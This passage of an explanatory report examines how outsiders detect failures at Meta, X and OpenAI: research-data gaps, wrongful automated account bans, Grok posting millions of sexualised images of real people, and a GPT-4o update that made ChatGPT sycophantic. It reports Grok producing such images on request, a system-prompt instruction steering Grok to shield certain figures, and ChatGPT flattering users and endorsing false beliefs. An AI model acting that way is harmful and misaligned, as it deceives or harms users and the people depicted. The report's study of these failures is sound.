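Other researchers relied on data that Facebook prepared for them. Through Social Science One, a partnership set up in 2018, the company gave academics data on how users viewed and shared links. In August 2021, it published a report on the most widely viewed content in the United States. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the report did not match the academics' dataset. In September, Facebook told the academics that their dataset left out about half of its US users, who had not engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to infer their political leanings.

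The missing users were less interested in politics than the rest, and many of the academics wanted to study political interest. Research that used the data could therefore have made Americans on Facebook look more political than they were. The company apologised and blamed a technical error. Nothing suggests that it corrupted the data on purpose, and Facebook itself published the report that exposed the mistake. But the academics had worked with the faulty data until Facebook happened to release that report, which gave them figures to compare it with.

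Facebook bought CrowdTangle in 2016. Journalists, researchers and election monitors used it to see which public posts were attracting the most likes, shares and comments, often within hours. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close the tool, and it did so on 14 August, less than twelve weeks before the US presidential election. Meta said CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture because it did not show how many people had seen a post. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, does include views, which partly supports this explanation. But access is narrower. Academics and non-profit researchers have to apply, and Meta did not open the library to most commercial news organisations, whose reporters had been among CrowdTangle's heaviest users. EU law now gives some outside researchers a right to platforms' data and requires the largest platforms to keep public advertising libraries.

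### Experiments and findings

Even when researchers have better access, an operator that can change its system during a study can influence the results. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to run experiments with outside academics. In one of them, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. After three months, the change had not significantly affected the users' political polarisation, though they had seen more content from untrustworthy sources. Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented this and related papers as further evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

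Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that changed the ranking of posts, and that the share of misinformation in what users saw fell by about a quarter. The comparison group therefore spent part of the experiment with a feed that had unusually little misinformation. If the ordinary feed contained more, the study could have made Meta's ranking look better than it normally was. Meta had said publicly in November 2020 that it was taking temporary steps to slow inaccurate claims about the vote, so neither the measures nor their purpose was secret. The original results may well be right for those months, but they are a weaker guide to the feed people had before the election or after Meta lifted the measures.

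Meta also decides whether to publish its own research. In November 2025, lawyers for US school districts suing the company described a 2020 internal study called Project Mercury. Meta's staff, working with the research firm Nielsen, had asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. According to the court filing, these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The lawyers quoted an employee who feared that the company would look like a tobacco firm that had withheld its findings on cigarettes.

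Stone said that Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. Experiments of this kind do have a real problem, because participants know they have given up Facebook and may expect to feel better. Meta's staff had raised this objection internally, arguing that media coverage had influenced the participants. But outside economists published a similar experiment in 2020, in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported a small improvement in well-being. Publication let other researchers judge that experiment's weaknesses, and Meta could have published Project Mercury with the same caveats.

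In a separate case, US states accused Meta of deceiving the public about harm to children. On 29 June 2026 the judge allowed the deception claims to proceed (Claims Journal, *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States' Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children*, 2026). Meta said the evidence would show its long-standing commitment to young people. In August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly all the states in a settlement that does not decide who was right about the evidence.

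The six episodes deprived outsiders of different things. The Ad Library case is the only one in which the known documents record an aim to change what investigators would find. None of the episodes involved an AI model misreporting its own failures.

| Episode | What outsiders lost | How they lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Ad Library searches, from 2024 | A fair sample of scam ads | Staff deleted the ads that regulators were likely to find |
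| NYU Ad Observatory, 2021 | Tools for studying political ads | Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing privacy |
| Social Science One dataset, 2021 | Data on about half of US users | Facebook made what it called a technical error |
| CrowdTangle, 2024 | A fast tool that journalists could use | Meta replaced it with a fuller but more restricted one |
| 2020 election studies | Data on the ordinary feed, for part of the experiment | Meta changed the ranking to limit false claims about the vote |
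| Project Mercury, 2020 | A finding about harm to users | Meta ended the study and did not publish it, citing its method |

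## Wrongful account bans by automated moderation

Meta also controls who may use its platforms. From mid-2025, large numbers of Instagram and Facebook users complained that the company's automated moderation had banned them by mistake, often on accusations of child sexual exploitation. Wrongful bans are particularly hard for users to recognise as part of a pattern, because they are shut out of the platform where they would normally look for others with the same problem.

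### From a score to a ban

Meta does not publish the full workings of its moderation software, but automated moderation generally follows the same steps. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, scores how likely a post or account is to break a rule. The software acts on anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator, often before a person has looked at it. The user can then appeal, and the appeal may go to a human reviewer or to more software.

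Most violations of Meta's rules lead at worst to a strike, which expires after a year, and Meta disables an account only after a certain number of strikes. But it can disable an account after a single violation if the user posts child sexual exploitation material. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a June 2026 decision by the body that Meta created to review its moderation, calls this the "one and done" approach. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) notes that Meta extended the approach in July 2025 to people who like or save such material. Many of the disputed bans came before that change.

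When Meta bans accounts for child exploitation, it has to weigh missed offenders against wrongful bans, as it does with its 95% threshold for scam advertisers. Its threshold for child exploitation is not publicly known, but the pressure to act early is much stronger than with scams, because a missed offender may go on to abuse a child.

### Why an accurate classifier accuses innocent people

The figures here are illustrative, not an estimate for Meta. Suppose a platform checks 100 million accounts, and 1 in 10,000 belongs to someone who shares child abuse material. The classifier catches 95% of these 10,000 offenders and correctly clears 99.9% of innocent users. The platform therefore bans 9,500 offenders and the remaining 0.1% of innocent users, about 100,000 people, so only about 9% of its bans are correct.

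If *p* is the share of users who are offenders, *s* the share of offenders that the classifier catches and *f* the share of innocent users that it flags, then

share of bans that are correct = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Because *p* is tiny, the result depends heavily on *f*:

| Innocent users flagged (*f*) | Offenders banned | Innocent users banned | Share of bans that are correct |
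|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,500 | about 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | about 10,000 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 9,500 | about 1,000 | 90% |

In practice, raising the threshold to reduce *f* would also let more offenders through, which the table ignores.

An appeal can correct these errors only if it adds new information or uses a different assessor. With *f* at 0.1%, a reviewer who recognised nine in ten of the 100,000 wrongful bans would leave about 10,000 in place. If the appeal puts the same material through the same classifier, the score will be the same and all 100,000 people will stay banned. The Oversight Board made this objection to automated appeals in its June decision. It wanted users to be able to give written reasons, and companies to prioritise human review in edge cases.

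### How banned users found each other

A subpostmaster accused by the Post Office could still talk to other subpostmasters, but a banned Instagram user cannot post on Instagram, and opening a new account breaks Meta's rules. Some people told the Oversight Board that they had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, and still got no meaningful help. Others said Meta had banned their new accounts too.

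Users who remain on the platform are unlikely to notice a pattern. If 1 in 1,000 users were wrongly banned at random, as in the first row of the table, someone with 200 friends would have an 18% chance of knowing at least one of them and less than a 2% chance of knowing two. The accusation also discourages banned users from speaking, since few would want to tell their friends that a company had linked them to child abuse.

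David (a pseudonym), a man from Aberdeen, lost his Instagram account on 4 June 2025 over alleged child sexual exploitation. He appealed that day, and Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts. He found many others facing the same accusation in a Reddit thread, according to the BBC story that Muffett (2025) reposted as *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules*. The thread was an out-of-band channel because Meta does not own Reddit.

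Later that month, thousands of Facebook groups disappeared, including groups about parenting, gaming and saving money. ARY News' *Facebook groups report mass bans after Meta technical error* (2025) describes vague notices that accused some of them of nudity or "terrorism-related" content. Meta told Social Media Today that a "technical error" had affected some groups and that it had resolved the problem. Some groups had millions of members, so many people could notice the loss at once, which may be one reason Meta acknowledged the fault so quickly.

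Meta denied that there was a wider problem with bans on Facebook or Instagram. By August 2025 more than 500 people had contacted the BBC, over 36,000 had signed a petition, and thousands more were complaining on Reddit and elsewhere. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* tells several of their stories. None of these users learned which post had supposedly broken the rules, so they could compare the accusations but not the posts that had triggered them. A 21-year-old woman in Texas wondered whether the cause was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Meta restored her account without explanation about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

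The case of Ryan, a former teacher in London, shows that human review can fail as well. Meta banned him in May under its child exploitation policy, and the BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed and upheld the ban in June. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience, Meta banned him again.

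Such reversals are better evidence than the petition, because people whom Meta had banned correctly also had a reason to sign. The number of news stories is also weak evidence, because some repeat earlier reporting. CTV News in Canada drew on the BBC's interviews, and the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. However, ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025) reports that the Los Angeles television station received numerous emails from its own viewers. Together, this evidence establishes that Meta wrongly accused some users of child sexual exploitation and that many more believed it had done the same to them, but not how many of them were right.

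Meta's denial may have been sincere. As the illustration shows, a classifier can wrongly flag thousands of people while working as its designers expected, so staff looking for a malfunction would not find one. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, 6,350 people would have wrongly lost their accounts. For them, this would still be a systematic failure, with the choice of threshold as its common cause.

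The bans isolated users as a side effect, and nothing made public suggests that Meta banned people to stop them from complaining. However, people at Meta did decide to keep refusing comment while they restored individual accounts that journalists had asked about.

### More automation in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It also introduced an AI support assistant for account problems. Meta said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. It gave no absolute error rate, so the number of wrongful bans remained unknown.

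Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, summarised a New York Times investigation from July. By then, the petition had more than 60,000 signatures. Meta had banned the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened.

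Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. A 13% reduction would still leave 87,000 of the 100,000 wrongful bans in the illustration. Roberts also defended the new system by saying that Meta's older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper had raised. He thereby confirmed that Meta's tools had made those bans, which the company had refused to comment on in 2025.

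It is unclear how many appeals people now review. Constantin writes that Meta gave AI more power over appeals, but Meta's March announcement listed appeals against account bans among the decisions in which people would keep "a key role", which could still leave most appeals to software. In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not let her appeal again. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian press reports, adds that she could reach only AI chatbots, which could not resolve the problem. The speed of the decision suggests that it was automated but does not prove it. There is no sign that the chatbots gave her false information about other users' bans.

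On 17 October 2026, during a day of nationwide demonstrations, Meta took down the prominent Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. Meta restored the account after only about 90 minutes and publicly called the suspension an error that evening, as Legum (2026) reported in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*. According to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026), Meta said that a tool linked to Anthropic's Claude had set off its automated security systems by reading posts and hashtags at about four times normal human browsing speed. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error, and asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme that can guarantee important civic accounts a human review before Meta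 acts against them.

### The Oversight Board's two cases

In June, the Oversight Board issued its first decision on an account ban, agreeing with Meta's ban of an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist. The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Many came from people who said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation content that they had never posted.

The Board could not take up the commenters' own cases because its rules do not allow user appeals over disabled accounts. Meta had referred the June case itself. The decision set out principles for the industry but made no formal recommendations to Meta. On 2 December the Board announced a second case referred by Meta, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), about an Instagram profile that showed Romanian fascist leaders. A human reviewer had examined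 the profile before the ban. The Board has therefore learned a good deal about wrongful bans from public comments, but neither case tests an automated accusation that the user disputes.

### Outside appeal as a detector

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also lets EU residents take a moderation decision to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decisions. Such a body receives complaints from many users, so it could in principle detect a failure common to them.

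One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and is free for users. It asks the platform for the disputed content, or for the last post that led to an account's suspension, and checks whether the decision followed the platform's rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

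| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of these against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| All | about 12,400 | about 2,900 | 59% |

The overall figure of 59% is weak evidence about bans, because most of the decisions behind it concerned content that platforms had left up. The disputes also did not come from a random sample of users. Three civil society groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about content left up, and people with strong cases may be more willing to wait an average of 65 days for a decision.

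Platforms also affect the results by sending or not sending the content. The centre made 72% of its decisions by default, without seeing what the user had posted. Counting these as wins for users would raise the share of decisions against platforms from 59% to 88%. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre calls platforms "unable or unwilling" to provide it. Some platforms say they cannot find the post, and it is unclear from the figures whether the cause is poor record-keeping or a decision to withhold evidence.

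The centre reviewed too few account cases to establish the error rate. If it decided about 50 of 5,000 disputes for the user after seeing the content, and nobody knows the truth about some 4,850 others, then between 1% and 98% of the 5,000 suspensions were wrongful. The trend is also hard to interpret. There were nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but in between the centre had begun to accept cases about Instagram and about suspended accounts.

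The centre also refuses disputes about child sexual abuse material and hacked accounts, so it cannot detect the failure behind the most serious complaints, however many Europeans it affects. It can find patterns when platforms do send it content. For example, it disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, though that figure is based on 100 cases. Even when the centre reaches a decision, platforms may not act on it. After more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' disputes, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

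In its June decision, the Oversight Board asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each "one and done" rule. This would supply the missing total, but the Board did not ask how many of those bans they later reverse. Outsiders would need both numbers to estimate how often the accusations are wrong, and vetted researchers may be able to request them under the same EU law. If software that repeats its first mistake decides the appeals, the number of reversals would be only a minimum count of wrongful bans.

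## Grok on X: one company's AI in the chatbot and the feed

For about two weeks from late December 2025, the chatbot Grok answered users' requests on X by posting sexualised images of real people. Because the posts were public, three outside groups could estimate the number of images. Meta's wrongful bans were hard to count because the banned users were no longer visible.

The company that ran Grok also ran the site where people would see the images and complain about them. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and has owned X since March 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, also controls the For You feed, the ranked list of posts people see by default when they open X, and describes the software behind it as "Grok-based".

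### Several systems called Grok

The chatbot writes text and makes images in answer to requests. It does not decide what the feed shows, which depends on a ranking model that predicts how a particular user will react to a particular post. Both models are transformers, neural networks that learn from sequences, but the chatbot learned from sequences of words and the ranking model learns from users' past actions. X (2026) explains in the notes to the feed's code that its engineers adapted for recommendations the transformer from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released openly. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* says the feed probably uses a specialised model rather than the published Grok. SpaceXAI, the name under which the company now publishes its code, keeps the feed's code and the chatbot's instructions in separate repositories.

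The two systems are not wholly independent, however. In May 2026 X published a set of classifiers called Grox, which detect spam and breaches of its rules. Mick, a user who read the December 2026 code with the help of another chatbot, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a Grok-based check now labels posts that fish for replies, and that the feed can ignore predicted replies when ranking those posts. Mick could not confirm that this rule was active, because one switch was missing from the public code.

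In February 2025, users discovered that somebody at xAI had steered Grok's answers through its system prompt, the written instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation. Users who asked who spread the most misinformation on X could see, in the reasoning that Grok displayed, an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that a former OpenAI employee had added the instruction without approval, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out.

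Even if that explanation is incomplete, a person wrote the instruction and the model followed it. There is no sign that the model tended to protect Musk on its own. Users could find the instruction because it was in plain language and Grok repeated it. After another unauthorised change in May 2025, xAI began to publish the chatbot's prompts. The feed's ranking model has no comparable text for users to read. An operator who wanted to steer it would change its training data, its filters or the weight it gives to different reactions.

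### How the feed ranks a post

X released the code for the current feed on 20 January 2026. Musk had said that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November, as Social Media Today reported, so a version of this system was probably running when the image failure began. Each time a user loads the feed, the software goes through seven steps:

1. It retrieves the user's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow.
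2. It collects recent posts from those accounts. To find posts by strangers, it converts the user's history and the available posts into lists of numbers and selects the posts that match the user best.
3. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords that the user has muted.
4. The transformer estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, blocking its author or reporting it.
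5. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
6. It reduces the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of strangers' posts and selects the highest.
7. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

If *P* is the probability of an action and *w* is its weight, then

score = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*P*₁₅.

The weights are positive for actions such as replies and negative for actions such as reports. X withheld the weights' values until August 2026, when *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) listed them. The example below uses four of the August weights and invented probabilities.

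| Action | Weight | Calm complaint | Shocking image, amused viewer | Same image, viewer likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.013** | **0.077** | **−0.103** |

The image scores nearly six times as high as the complaint for the amused viewer, mainly because it attracts replies, but it scores below zero for the other viewer. The people most likely to report an image may therefore be the least likely to see it in their feeds, much as Facebook users who ignore scam ads may see few of them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system is designed only to show each person what they will respond to.

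The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of reports. X added a note explaining this after the weights came out and some users concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. Actual reports mainly influence recommendations to people who behave like the user who reported the post, and they count only if that user came across the post in the home feed. These limits protect authors from organised campaigns, but they also mean that a person who follows a link to a harmful post and reports it has little effect on who else sees it.

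Some other features make it harder for users to notice that their complaints match. The transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates. This keeps scores consistent, but it also means that a hundred similar complaints do not directly raise the score of any one of them. By August, a later step spaced out similar posts to add variety. The feed also dropped posts after 48 hours, so if two people described the same fault a week apart, their posts would not appear in it together, though the two could still find each other through search.

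X also labels posts for things such as spam or some kinds of sexual content. Some labels leave a post visible to the author's followers but stop the feed from recommending it to anyone else. The author still sees the post and gets the usual reactions from followers, so the restriction is hard to notice. In August, X began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets a random group of users download a summary of the labels on their accounts and posts. It could help a user learn that X had limited the reach of their complaint, but not whether X had also limited similar complaints from other people.

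### What X published and what it withheld

The January release described the system's structure but left out much of what determines its behaviour. X removed the weights "for security reasons", although its 2023 release had included them. It also omitted the trained model and its training data. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz said, "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model". John Thickstun of Cornell University called the release "redacted" and said that nobody could use it for an audit. PPC Land (2026) noted that the release also lacked the code for ranking advertisements, which Musk had promised.

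The change to a learned model also made the code less informative. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI says that preferences for Musk's posts were visible in earlier versions of the code. Any such preference would now be in the model's learned parameters. Wiedemann believes that training on likes and replies favours populist and right-wing accounts because anger gets reactions, but the January code was not enough to show whether he is right.

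Later releases filled some of the gaps. In May, X added a small trained model, code for placing ads and the Grox classifiers. The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release included the weights, the filters and the software that X uses to train and run the ranking model, along with synthetic data for experiments.

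This is far more than Meta has published about its feeds, but it does not prove that X runs the same code with the same settings. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged the problem in July, when he promised to release X's entire codebase and invite third parties to check that the live system matched it. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, some unnamed academics saw the August code before its release, but reading code in advance is a weaker check than comparing it with the running system. X's record is also a reason for caution. Musk promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but Social Media Today later found that X had never updated it.

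### The image failure

On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users alter pictures with Grok. A user could reply to someone else's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in sexual poses, and some did the same with pictures of children. Interest surged on 31 December after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

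X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January. Six days later it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun to investigate.

This failure was easier to recognise as a shared one than most of the others described so far. A woman whose picture Grok had altered could find the result under her own post, with Grok named as its author, and could see Grok doing the same to others. Users often called on Grok in other people's conversations. *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026), found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok's account were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all requests to Grok, including ordinary questions.

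### Why the three counts differ

The third count came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its main figures.

| | Bouchaud, AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues, New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
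| Dates of those images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Classifier | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 100 images checked by hand | Two AI models, with some posts checked by hand | AI-assisted statistical analysis |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
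| Estimated total | None | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million |

The AI Forensics and New York Times results are closer than they look. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in the AI Forensics sample, so about 43% of its images showed women dressed that way. The New York Times figure was 41%, although it measured sexualised imagery rather than minimal attire, and six of the eight days in the AI Forensics sample came before the surge.

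The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million also comes mostly from what each group counted and how strictly it classified the images. The center included men and children, and it counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The newspaper counted only women and described its estimate as conservative. The center's period was two days longer, but this explains little of the gap, since applying its 65% figure to the newspaper's 4.4 million images still gives about 2.9 million.

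Sampling error matters much less. The center found 12,995 sexualised images among its 20,000 and scaled this up:

estimated total = images posted × (sexualised images in sample / sample size).

If the sample was truly random, the 65% should be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less certain. The center found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which it scaled up to 23,338. Random variation alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any classifier mistakes would widen it. Among images of people who looked 18 or younger, Bouchaud's manual check found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the AI Forensics sample, compared with 0.5% of the center's, but the two groups again used different dates and definitions.

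The totals don't show how many people were victims, because one person may appear in many images. In 2023, for example, the website Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. The center also did not establish how many of the images lacked consent. According to *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the center did not examine the original photographs or the requests. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, still calls all 3 million images non-consensual. Many clearly were, but nobody has published a count of those that were.

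### Public replies and private images

All three groups could sample Grok's output because its account posted the images publicly. The newspaper got its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X. The groups had to work quickly because posts were being removed. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that by 15 January, only 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still publicly accessible in posts. A researcher who started counting from visible posts that day would have missed most of these images. Removing them was plainly right, and X arguably did too little, since Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that pictures remained available at their direct addresses after the posts had gone.

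Grok's own app and website offered no such public record, so researchers could test what these services would produce but could not sample what other users had requested. In a follow-up, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images on X with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The app and website could still produce much more explicit images, including full nudity. A regulator who looked only at X would therefore have seen a large improvement without knowing how many users had moved to the private services. The same problem arose when Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, but nothing suggests that xAI restricted the public replies to mislead anyone counting the images.

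Grok's own statements could not supply the missing information. Bouchaud mentions a post in which Grok's account acknowledged the abuse, but the chatbot writes such posts in response to users and has no access to a tally of its own failures. X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times's request for comment.

### The risk reports and the Commission's investigation

EU law probably required X to consider the danger in advance. X is designated under the Digital Services Act as a very large online platform, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such platforms must identify and reduce the systemic risks their services create, and report on them every year. They must also assess a new function before launch if it is likely to critically affect those risks.

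In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and described it as under control. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The omission could reflect a narrow reading of the law, an oversight or a wish to avoid scrutiny, and the reports don't show which. Whatever the reason, X's own staff decided what the reports would cover, and the reports gave regulators no warning about Grok.

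On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), says the case also covers the lack of a risk assessment before launch. At the same time, the Commission extended its December 2023 investigation into X's recommender system, so it is now examining both the chatbot and the feed. It had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over researchers' access to data.

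In early December 2026, the Grok investigation still had no outcome. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions will help if the Commission does not enforce existing duties. Vergnolle also points to Grok's safety team, which reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

### Whether the feed hid or spread the images

Within days, the images caused an international outcry, much of it on X itself, so the feed did not hide the failure for long. No evidence has emerged that X suppressed complaints about Grok, although nobody outside the company has measured how the feed ranked them.

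There is better evidence that the platform as a whole spread the images. Grok posted them into public threads, and Musk promoted the feature to a very large audience just before the surge. The feature was two days old by then, so some of the surge might have happened without him. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, did not mention the images, but said that engagement had reached a record over the previous four days. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. High engagement would not prove this.

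The ranked feed's contribution is much less clear. Its scoring formula rewards posts that people are likely to answer, which would have favoured many of these threads. But X's filters can keep sexual content out of strangers' feeds. The images were also posted as replies, and Mick reports that by December 2026 the feed recommended only original posts, not replies, from accounts that a user did not follow. If that rule already applied in January, the feed would not have shown strangers Grok's replies, though it could have shown them the posts that the replies appeared under. People would then have seen the images mainly by opening the threads, by following shared links, or because they followed Grok or the users involved.

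The published code cannot show what the feed did in January because X keeps changing it. The weight for "not interested", for example, went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, and X has not published the weights it used in January. The three outside counts cannot show it either, since they measured how many images Grok posted and not how many people saw them. An investigator would need X's logs from those weeks, which the Commission has the power to demand, to see how often each image appeared, whether viewers reached it through the feed or a thread, and how far complaints about it spread.

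## ChatGPT: failures in private conversations that only the provider can count

Outside groups could estimate how many sexualised images Grok had made because it posted them in public threads, but ChatGPT conversations are private, and only OpenAI can search all of them. Outsiders still learned of one systematic failure within days in April 2025, because users published their conversations. Users' delusions, emotional dependence and suicidal crises were much harder to detect from outside, and the best-known figures for them come from OpenAI.

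### The April 2025 update

In spring 2025 ChatGPT normally ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the previous May. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to the model over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was behaving badly. They changed its system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

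The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The effect depends on how much weight the ratings get. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan, and the two signals give an honest reply and a flattering one the following invented scores.

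| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Score with 20% weight on ratings | Score with 60% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Training favours the honest reply until the ratings make up about 43% of the score, and the flattering reply above that share. OpenAI has not published the real weights. In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

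OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the training had just rewarded, so it was poorly suited to finding this fault. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

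The rating buttons are also a reporting channel, and here they missed failures because a person whom ChatGPT has flattered into a bad decision may well press thumbs-up. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to suppress complaints, but it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who noticed a difference therefore had no announcement to connect it to.

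### Why this fault became public

People on X and Reddit made the connection by comparing conversations. Dai and colleagues found that some users complained of worse answers to quantitative questions, while others posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing flat-earth beliefs. Many acted as informal testers, inventing absurd or dangerous prompts to see how far it would go.

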